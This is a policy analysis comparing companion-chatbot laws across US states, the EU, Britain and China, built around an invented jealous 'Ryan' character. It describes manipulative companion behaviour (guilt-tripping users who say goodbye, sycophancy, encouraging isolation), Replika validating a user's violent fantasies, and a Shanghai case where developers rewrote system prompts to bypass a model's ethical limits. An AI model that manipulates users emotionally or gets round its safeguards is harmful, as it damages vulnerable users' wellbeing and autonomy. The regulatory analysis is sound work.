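All twelve laws require companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. Oregon's requirements are among the most detailed. The company must use evidence-based methods, provide a link to the national crisis line and, if the user keeps expressing such thoughts, intervene further in a way based on clinical best practice. California, Oregon and Washington also require companies to report how many crisis referrals they make. Those totals will be a poor measure of harm because they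 will include false alarms and omit crises the software didn't recognise.

Washington's law also requires the protocol to cover eating disorders, and it requires companies to take reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm. These rules give adults some protection from characters like the "toxic boyfriend" that Graphika found encouraging users not to eat. Protocols are less useful when users only hint that they are in danger. Connecticut's applies to statements "clearly indicating" a risk, so it might not cover messages like Sewell Setzer's last ones to Dany, which were about coming home.

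Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors, such as blocking sexually explicit content or providing parental controls. New York's older law and Rhode Island's do not. Suppose a 15-year-old registers as an adult but tells Ryan about a school exam:

- In California, the extra duties apply only if the company actually knows that the user is a minor, so it could argue that it didn't.
- In Oregon and Connecticut, having reason to believe it is enough, and the remark about the exam might count.
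- Colorado requires commercially reasonable methods of estimating age. Georgia does too, but only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

Several of the laws also bar companies from letting a chatbot pose as a mental health professional. Colorado's ban also covers posing as other health care providers, dietitians and lawyers. Such a rule fits the case of "Emilie", the Character.AI character that posed as a psychiatrist with a false licence number, better than Pennsylvania's older medical licensing law does, because it directly addresses a chatbot's claims about itself. At least eight other state laws cover only mental health chatbots.

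### Washington and Oregon on manipulation

Washington's law has the more detailed rules on manipulation. They apply when the company knows that the user is a minor, or when the chatbot is directed at minors. The company must then take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship, including:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
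- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partnership
- acting distressed, lonely, guilty or abandoned when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or complete emotional reliance on the companion
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks
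- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

If Ryan behaved as written, he would use at least three of these techniques, because he is a boyfriend, pleads when the user says goodnight, and resents the sister. A school bully who calls the user worthless might use none. The list isn't exhaustive, so the state could argue that humiliation also keeps some users attached, but the law fits clingy characters much better than cruel ones.

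The rule on goodbyes applies whether Ryan's pleading came from the company's training or from his creator. Other parts of the list are easier to dispute because they cover outputs "designed" to isolate the user or discourage breaks. A platform could argue that it designed no such outputs and that Ryan's creator wrote his jealousy.

Oregon's shorter list for minors covers rewards or affirmations meant to maximise use, appeals to guilt or sympathy when the user tries to leave, and false statements about the companion's identity or abilities. "I exist solely for you, remember?" would probably break the rule on guilt and sympathy. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" probably wouldn't, although it delayed people longest in the goodbye experiments. In Washington, a prosecutor could at least argue that this second line discourages the user from taking a break.

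Oregon also restricts simulated romantic interest, simulated emotional dependence and role-played romance between adults and minors. The last fits the teacher-pupil stories on Character.AI. But the law lists all three as examples of statements that would make a reasonable person believe they were talking to a human. A company could argue that a clearly labelled fictional teacher misleads nobody and so falls outside the restriction. If that argument succeeded, it would defeat much of the restriction's purpose.

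### Connecticut changed its test

Connecticut's law lets a company offer minors a companion if it has taken measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the harms the law lists. An early version of the bill was stricter and would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that was "capable of" certain harmful actions, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Tobey and colleagues still describe the law in roughly the terms of that early version.

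The change matters because almost any language model can give a harmful reply if somebody pushes it hard enough, so the earlier test could have kept nearly all companions from minors. Under the enacted test, a single terrible reply doesn't prove a violation if the company's safeguards were good enough. The enacted test is weak because the industry has no settled standard for characters such as a jealous boyfriend, and a platform whose competitors do little could argue that it doesn't have to do more.

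Connecticut's list of harms to minors includes encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or violence, discouraging them from seeking help, and any romantic or sexual interaction. It also includes nearly the same manipulative techniques as Washington's law, but only if somebody intended them to extend the conversation. Ryan is off limits to minors in Connecticut mainly because he is a boyfriend character, and a kind boyfriend would be too. It is again harder to tell whether the law covers the school bully, unless he encourages users to hurt themselves or somebody else.

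One SB 5 rule goes further for adults than anything in the Washington or Oregon laws. It requires the crisis protocol to include measures to prevent output that "encourages suicide, self-harm or physical violence", whatever the user's age. Sarai's praise for Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill the Queen is a clear example of what the rule should prevent. Read literally, the rule could also apply to a mafia husband who urges the user's character to shoot a rival, but it wouldn't apply to a husband who slaps the user in the story, since he doesn't encourage anyone else to be violent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the law leaves key terms such as "evidence-based methods" undefined, so companies will have to guess how strict the protocol should be.

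### New York bars characters until it knows the user's age

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate bill *S. 9051-B* (2026) on 28 October. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, with exemptions for customer service, internal business tools and narrow research or technical assistance. Unlike the four laws above, it has no exemption for video games.

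The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. The lines in the right-hand column are invented examples.

| Unsafe feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions | "I'm Ryan. I'm 27." |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "I'm your boyfriend." |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | "I hate it when you go out." |
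| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're always right." |
| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | "You seem sad tonight." |
| Using health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before | "Did you see your sister yesterday?" |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | "I'm as real as you are." |
| Other companionship features that the attorney general specifies | – |
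| Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | "Skip dinner for me." |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | "Don't tell your mother about us." |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | A plea to stay in place of a crisis message |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | An explicit scene |

A company may provide these features only if it has used an approved method to check the user's age and doesn't know the user to be a minor. It can't rely on a user's own claim to be over 18, though it may accept a claim to be under 18. The company must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company.

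The first feature alone rules out almost all role-play. It applies to Ryan, but also to a gentle elf or to Abraham Lincoln answering questions for a history lesson. The twelve features don't include cruelty or violence towards the user. New York protects teenagers from abusive characters mostly by barring characters in general. A general assistant that insulted a teenager without claiming any feelings might not break the law.

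Adults face the same restrictions until a company checks their age, after which they can use the Ryan character unchanged again. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, along with damages, the company's profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare. The law takes effect about nine weeks after the signing.

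### California adds risk assessments and audits

California's approach was much lighter at first. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires disclosures and a suicide protocol. For known minors, it also requires break reminders every three hours and measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. It has no rule on manipulation, so Ryan would not violate it by making a 15-year-old feel guilty for leaving.

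The governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. According to the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure, but the two halted it in favour of ordinary legislation. The result was SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to an AI chatbot.

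From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, according to the official summary published by CalMatters. The assessment must include results for each harm the law covers. Independent auditors will check whether the company complies, but their reports will stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law also makes companies responsible for preventing romantic role-play with minors and emotional manipulation of them. It belongs to a set of children's bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

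Testing before release could catch problems that a filter misses, but its usefulness depends heavily on what counts as a new chatbot. If every character counted, Character.AI would have needed millions of assessments. If only the underlying system counts, the result will depend on which characters the company tests. A platform that tested only its trip planners would look safe, and because the audits are confidential, outside researchers may have no way to know that it left out other characters.

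### What an adult can rely on

The table compares five of the laws, all of which will be in force by 1 January 2027.

| Law | In force from | Whom it protects | Limits on manipulation | Limits on violence or abuse by a character | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | None | Suicide and self-harm content only | Injured users |
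| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Everyone, with extra rules for likely minors | For minors | Encouraging suicide or self-harm only | Injured users |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors and products aimed at minors | For minors | Encouraging or describing self-harm only | Attorney general and injured users |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 January 2027 | Everyone, with extra rules for likely minors | For minors | Encouraging self-harm or physical violence | Attorney general |
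| New York S. 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Minors and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | For the same group | Promoting self-harm or disordered eating, but the law bars most characters for this group anyway | Attorney general |

Washington's law entitles adults who talk to Ryan to regular notices that he is an AI, reasonable measures to stop him claiming otherwise, and a crisis protocol. Connecticut's law also protects adults from encouragement to commit violence. None of the five laws stops Ryan from insulting an adult whose age has been checked, isolating them from friends or pleading with them not to leave. For most complaints about manipulation, adults must therefore rely on older consumer protection and liability law. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under older consumer laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to *New York enacts ban on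 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

The right to sue varies too. California and Oregon let an injured user claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an Oregon teenager said goodbye to Ryan 50 times and Ryan made them feel guilty each time, the claim could be worth $50,000, or only $1,000 if the court treated the company's poor safeguards as a single violation. Washington's Consumer Protection Act lets people sue over injury to their business or property, so a family could recover a subscription fee more easily than compensation for distress.

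### Objections from business and pressure from Washington, D.C.

New York's law combines several measures that technology groups dislike. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective social media rules such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws.

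State laws already differ, so companies have to send some minors a notice every hour and others every three hours. They can comply with both rules by using the shorter interval everywhere, as Gluck expects some to do. Following New York's rule everywhere would be far more disruptive, because a platform would have to withhold nearly all its characters from every American whose age it hadn't checked. The objection to blanket bans is also fairly strong for New York's law, which treats an Abraham Lincoln character much like Ryan. But a narrower law has to define manipulation or abuse, and the disputes over words like "designed" and "intended" show how difficult that is.

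Free-speech challenges are also likely. Gluck thinks Oregon's limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence may raise First Amendment concerns, and New York's restrictions on fictional characters go much further.

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are also seeking definitions that would exempt some of their key products. If general assistants were exempt, for example, a teenager could ask one to play Ryan and none of the companion rules would apply.

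Regulators can settle some of these questions later. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expect the rules to shape how the state enforces its law.

Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills on 29 June 2026, but the Senate's versions differ, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four bills of its own on chatbots and addictive design. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

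Other federal proposals focus on chatbots. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The SAFE KIDS Act, from June 2026, would set national rules on child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

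In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a national law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the companion-chatbot laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. If Congress followed the order's proposal, the rules on manipulating minors would probably survive, but the few duties that protect adults would be at greater risk.

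## What do European Union and British rules require?

Neither the European Union nor Britain has a law specifically about abusive characters. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation that causes significant harm, which would apply to a character like Ryan only in serious cases. Britain's Online Safety Act covers characters that users publish but does not cover some private chats with a bot. In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers the power to close that gap for illegal content, but they have not yet used it. Adults can generally still talk to Ryan under both systems.

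### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright, and two of its bans could apply to characters. A 2026 report by DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university SciencesPo, and BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that AI companions violate the first ban and may violate the second. No court has endorsed this argument.

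The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if three things are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to.
- The distortion causes significant harm, or is likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 describe manipulative techniques as designed to influence behaviour, usually by exploiting people's biases and vulnerabilities. Ryan's plea when the user says goodnight exploits guilt, so it seems to fit this description. The platform could reply that it had no such purpose, because another user wrote the character.

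SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC would reject that defence. They interpret "purposeful" using EU product safety law, which gives more weight to a product's intended use than to the developer's state of mind. A company must also install safeguards that keep its product within that use. On this reading, a platform that openly permits manipulative characters may be in a weaker legal position than one that forbids them but enforces the ban poorly, because playing Ryan is part of the product's intended use. The platform would answer that the intended use is fiction, and the case could depend on which description a court accepted.

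It may not help the platform that users know Ryan is fictional. The two groups argue that someone can be aware of a deception and still be too caught up in it to resist.

The second condition, material distortion, is harder to meet. A user who chooses Ryan because they want an evening of drama is doing what they planned when they get it. In the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative replies typically kept people chatting for another minute or two, which is weak evidence of material distortion. A user who cancels a weekend with their sister because Ryan sulked about it would be a much stronger example.

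Most of the disagreement is about the third condition, harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal expressly mentioned psychological harm, but the final article does not specify any type of harm. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, so a user's severe depression after a year with Ryan could qualify in principle.

The harm must still be "significant". From the guidelines' examples, the two groups conclude that a companion meets this threshold when it creates dependency or addiction that can lead to self-harm or harm to others. They object that this permits manipulation below the threshold. Their summary claims that the condition often excludes psychological harm, but their detailed analysis supports only the narrower complaint that such harm must be severe. They want the law to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring a link to physical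 injury or material damage, perhaps by using the World Health Organization's definitions of mental health.

A lower threshold would make Ryan easier to ban, but a regulator would still have to link the harm to the character. The research on whether characters make people lonelier or more dependent is too weak to establish that link for users in general, so a case would probably depend on one person's chat logs and medical history.

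### Why a lonely adult gets less protection than a child

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. The ban applies only if the system also distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative technique. If a character called Ryan persuades a 14-year-old to stop seeing friends, a regulator could ask whether the product exploited the child's age, without deciding whether Ryan's jealousy is manipulation or fiction.

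Adults must belong to one of the listed groups. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the guidelines leave out people who are merely lonely or grieving, and possibly people with a temporary disability. This is a large gap, because Zhang and colleagues found that people with few close friends or relatives are more likely to use characters for companionship. A recently widowed 50-year-old who talks to Ryan every night would have to rely on the first ban. The autistic 17-year-old in the Texas lawsuit could have qualified through both age and disability if the case had arisen in Europe.

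### Three invented users

The two groups tested how three companion products treat vulnerable people, in sessions of about half an hour over six weeks between December 2025 and the end of January 2026. They invented one user for each product. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend and talked to Replika. "Maya" asked a therapist character on Character.AI about a violent relationship, and "Anna", a minor, used My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat.

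Replika started flirting with Mark while it was still set to "friend", and it proposed dates and hotel stays. It rejected his violent fantasies at first but later contributed suggestions. When he said that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. However, it became distant at the first sign of self-harm and sent helplines once he confirmed that he was suicidal.

Maya's therapist character correctly called her situation abuse but either left out domestic violence helplines or presented them as optional. It was inconsistent about whether it was a real professional, and it promised to keep her secrets even when she described danger to a child. Character.AI also sent reminder emails after a period of inactivity. My AI was the most cautious of the three. It refused romance and referred Anna to trusted adults and crisis services, though it sometimes ended a distressing conversation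 abruptly.

The testers also hinted in some chats that they were younger than they had declared. Replika asked whether the user was over 18. Character.AI and My AI carried on as before, although Character.AI had by then announced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s.

These tests are useful evidence about techniques, but they can't establish significant harm because no real person was at risk. Each invented user tried only one product, so some of the differences may come from the conversations rather than the companies' safeguards. The testers also didn't talk to any character written to be abusive. Replika's behaviour towards Mark is closer to the reverse of Ryan's, since the user is the potential abuser and the companion indulges him.

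All three products told users that they were talking to an AI, but only Character.AI kept the notice on screen throughout the chat. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC want transparency rules to require more, including a clear warning that the system has no professional training. Such a warning would have helped Maya more than it would help someone who chose Ryan for entertainment.

### The Replika fine

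European regulators have had more success with data protection law. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check ages properly.

The GDPR protects users in the EU wherever the company is based. A company needs one of several legal bases to use personal data, such as the user's consent, the need to fulfil a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the user's rights do not outweigh. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including data about health, sex life and political opinions, all of which users can easily reveal in romantic role-play.

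The two groups compared the companies' privacy policies and found that the companies justified similar activities on different legal grounds. Replika treats using a person's chats to improve their companion as part of its contract with them. Character.AI relies on legitimate interest to train its models on personal data. It also asks users to leave sensitive information out of their conversations, which is unrealistic on a site where characters made by strangers invite them to talk about love and sex.

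Replika treats users as having consented when they share sensitive details. In its policy, it promises not to use what they share for anything based on legitimate interest, but elsewhere it cites legitimate interest as its basis for training on small, anonymised portions of messages. The two groups consider these statements inconsistent. They also doubt that someone in distress, or under pressure from a manipulative design, can consent freely. If a regulator agreed, Ryan's pleading could matter legally because it undermined the user's consent, even if it broke no rule about manipulation.

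If a company relies on consent to process personal data, the GDPR by default requires a parent's consent for children under 16. A company that doesn't know which users are children can't ask their parents, so weak age checks lead to other violations.

None of the failures behind the fine concerned a character's conduct. Data protection law can still change characters indirectly, and may have done so in 2023, when Luka restricted erotic role-play after an earlier order from the same authority. But it would do little to stop a character like Ryan from insulting consenting adults on a platform that had a sound legal basis for processing personal data and checked ages carefully.

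### Consumer and platform law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that lead consumers into commercial decisions they would not otherwise make. It applies more readily to commercial manipulation than to scripted abuse. Ryan's jealousy, for example, isn't misleading if his profile advertises it, but the BIMOBIMO companion whose quarrels cost a user money could well fall under the directive.

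Replika also showed the testers subscription offers, increasingly at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement. The companion did not seem to detect these interruptions. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC see this as using intimacy to make money. They also think advertising can be misleading when it gives a product human qualities, as Character.AI's old slogan "AI that feels alive" did.

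Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and rational. If a company targets an identifiable vulnerable group, they judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, vulnerability can depend on a person's situation, so a lonely or grieving adult may have a better argument under the directive than under Article 5(1)(b). However, enforcement depends on separate national authorities, and the two groups think the directive deals poorly with manipulation built into a product's design.

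The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, is also hard to apply to characters. Ryan's public profile resembles the user posts that platforms must already moderate, but the platform's own model writes his replies. The strictest duties, including assessments of risks to society and annual independent audits, apply only to very large services. Snapchat reported 94.7 million average monthly users in the EU in mid-2025. Character.AI had about 20 million worldwide, so it is probably exempt from those duties, even though its characters are more likely to be abusive than Snapchat's My AI.

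The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission's consumer agenda of November 2025 lists manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation as priorities. The two groups want the new law to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation in AI companions, and to stop characters from impersonating licensed professionals. Such rules could restrict reminder messages and subscription offers during a quarrel without affecting Ryan's character.

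European users who are harmed may still struggle to get compensation. The Commission decided to withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, and the two groups think individuals cannot meet the burden of proof. They suggest making more use of an existing directive that lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once.

### Published characters and private chats in Britain

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. Ofcom regulates online services under the Online Safety Act 2023. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's library, explains that the Act applies to search engines and to services where users share content with each other. Separate rules apply to services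 that publish pornography.

Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media, so its effect on a chatbot depends on the product's other features. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the bot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornographic content.

| Where the user meets Ryan | Does the Act apply? |
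|---|---|
| His public profile on a character platform | Yes, as content that one user shares with others |
| A private chat with him on the same platform | Probably, because the chatbot is part of a service where users share content |
| A screenshot of the chat on social media | Yes, as user-generated content |
| A general assistant that searches the web | Yes, as a search service |
| A standalone companion app that meets all three of Ofcom's conditions | No |
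| A downloaded model on the user's own computer | Probably not, since no online service is involved |

The same line from Ryan can therefore have different legal consequences depending on whether the app has a sharing button. This distinction makes sense for social media, where harmful posts spread between users, but much less sense for a character that influences one user through private conversation.

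Even where the Act applies, it doesn't prohibit most of what Ryan does. Services must reduce the risk of illegal content for everyone, but jealousy and guilt-tripping are normally legal. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from certain legal material, including bullying, serious violence and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A character who calls a teenager worthless or tells them to skip dinner fits that list well, but Ryan's pleading doesn't. Washington State's law, by contrast, covers clingy characters better than cruel ones.

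In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which runs the AI character site Joi.com. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026), the regulator was concerned that the site lacked highly effective age checks to keep children away from pornography, and that Novi had not properly assessed whether children could use it. The site had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). The case is about children's access to the site, so a finding against Novi would not settle how the characters may treat adults.

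Ofcom also opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made by Grok. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). xAI offers its own companions in the Grok app, so this gap may affect company-written characters more than user-written ones.

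### What Parliament changed in 2026

The UK Parliament has passed two laws that could extend the rules, which both received royal assent on 29 April 2026. One of them, the Crime and Policing Act, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to cover "AI services", a term broad enough to include chatbots, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Any new duties for chatbots under this power would require further regulations.

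The government's consultation on how to use the power runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Once the regulations apply, companies would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine companies that don't comply up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A platform with revenue of £50 million could therefore be fined more than a third of that revenue.

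The amended Act, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, limits the power to "illegal AI-generated content" and the use of AI services for certain serious crimes. The government's examples of illegal content include child sexual abuse material and encouraging suicide or self-harm. The power should therefore cover a character that told a user to kill themselves, as one on Character.AI allegedly did, whatever app it was on. It would still not cover a standalone companion that made a teenager feel guilty for leaving, and it might not cover one that only mocked their weight.

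The second law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets ministers require online services to keep children out or restrict particular features, whether or not the content is illegal. A consultation that closed in May covered minimum ages, limits on features and time limits for AI chatbots, according to Osborne Clarke.

On 15 June the UK government announced that it would ban social media companies from serving under-16s. Press reports that day, including *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026), predicted that the restrictions would extend to chatbots. If ministers set a minimum age for companion chatbots, children below it would lose access to gentle characters as well as abusive ones such as Ryan, much as they will in New York.

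### Could role-play itself be a crime?

Some role-play may already be illegal in England and Wales. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, identifies two offences that could apply to simulated rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The Obscene Publications Act could cover the text of a published character. The offence of sending obscene or grossly offensive messages over a public network could cover the chat, even if no other person receives the messages and the user intends no harm.

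An adult could in theory commit the second offence by typing violent fiction to a chatbot. McGlynn and colleagues think prosecutions are unlikely, because the police have other priorities and few people know the law might apply. They want a review of the criminal law on such role-play, which they argue normalises abuse. Both offences concern obscene or grossly offensive material, so they don't fit Ryan well, whose lines are mostly ordinary sentences about where the user has been.

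McGlynn and colleagues also propose a new offence of "dangerous deployment", which a company or person would commit by releasing a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would cover chatbots whose output risks serious psychological harm to users. They compare the offence to dangerous driving, which is a crime even if nobody is hurt. Prosecutors would not have to prove that Ryan had injured anyone, unlike in an ordinary claim for compensation, but they would have to show that he posed a serious risk and that the platform could reasonably have reduced it. McGlynn and colleagues also want the Online Safety Act to apply all its duties to every chatbot, including the duties to protect children from legal but harmful material.

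## What do Chinese and Australian rules require?

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid companion services from verbally abusing or manipulating users of any age. A service that offered Ryan as written would probably break them. Australia's codes mostly restrict who can see certain kinds of content. Since March 2026, companies have had to keep sexual, self-harm and very violent material away from under-18s, but adults can still talk to Ryan. An Australian law passed in November 2026 may also limit how characters behave towards children.

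### China's measures on human-like services

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft interim measures on human-like AI interaction services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, according to the notice reprinted in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025). It issued the final measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. They are numbered Order No. 21 in the translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

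The final measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The draft covered emotional interaction of any duration. The final text also exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research. Ryan falls under both versions, but an Abraham Lincoln character that answers questions for a history lesson probably falls only under the draft.

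Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the final measures article by article. Article 8 forbids companies to generate several kinds of content or engage in several kinds of conduct, including:

- "language violence" that damages users' dignity and mental health
- encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm
- pandering to users excessively, making them emotionally dependent and damaging their real relationships
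- using emotional manipulation to get users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests
- obscene, pornographic or violent content

The first item covers a school bully who calls the user worthless, even if the user is an adult. None of the five American laws compared earlier gives adults that protection. The third and fourth items fit Ryan's jealousy. A company could argue that an insult in a story the user chose doesn't damage anyone's dignity, or that Ryan hasn't damaged a real relationship. But Latham & Watkins mention no exception for fiction, and even if those arguments succeeded, the ban on violent content could affect much dark romance.

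The rules require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to exit, and forbid it from using further conversation to keep them there. The service must also offer a convenient way to exit, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. If a typed goodbye counts as a request to exit, the rule would prohibit even "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the most effective line in the goodbye experiments. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the user's character says goodnight within the story.

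Companies also must not design a service to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted. This rule covers commercial manipulation whether or not it was written into a character. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must remind them that the content is AI-generated and, after every two hours of continuous use, tell them how long they have been using the service.

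### Crises, children and older users

If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If it detects a threat to life, such as a suicide plan, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The requirement to "intervene" leaves companies more choice than an earlier draft described in press reports, which required a human to take over the conversation when a user announced a suicide plan.

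The duty to contact someone goes well beyond the American crisis protocols, which mainly refer users to help. Under such a duty, the company might have alerted Sewell Setzer's mother if its software had recognised his messages as a warning. But some adults may stop confiding in a companion if it could report them to their family, and a suicide scene in a story could set off a false alarm.

The measures ban virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors, whether or not the character is abusive. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Companies must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and reminders that the character isn't real. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, limit spending and block particular characters.

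For older users, companies must give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the measures identify vulnerable people too crudely and should also account for users' mental state. A recently widowed 50-year-old, for example, would have only the general protections, although these are stronger than in Europe. 董 and 汪 also want clearer definitions and separate duties for direct and indirect service providers.

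A company must submit a safety assessment before it launches a human-like service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that it has done so. Fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000) in serious cases and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much greater threat. Latham & Watkins says the measures probably don't apply to companies based abroad, in which case they would do little for a Chinese user who reached an American character platform.

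### The Shanghai criminal case

Companion app developers in China can also go to prison. Two developers, whom the press calls Wang and Li, launched the companion app AlienChat in 2023. Police detained them in April 2024, when the app had 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

The Xuhui District People's Court examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of them, or 29%. The share among all users could be quite different, since paying users may want more explicit chats. In September 2025 the court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and another to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit, China Daily reports.

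AlienChat ran on a foreign company's model. According to the trade site ComplexDiscovery, the court found that the defendants had written and changed the system prompts to bypass the model's ethical limits. On this reasoning, the people who control a character's instructions are responsible for what it says, even though they didn't train the model or write the individual replies. The Shanghai court held the developers responsible for the app's side of private conversations, whereas an American company might argue under Section 230 that its users supplied the content.

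The reasoning depends on what the developers did to the model, so it may not apply when a user gets around safeguards that a platform left in place. It also concerns obscenity, so a version of Ryan who was jealous but not sexual would not have led to this conviction, though he might now break the 2026 measures.

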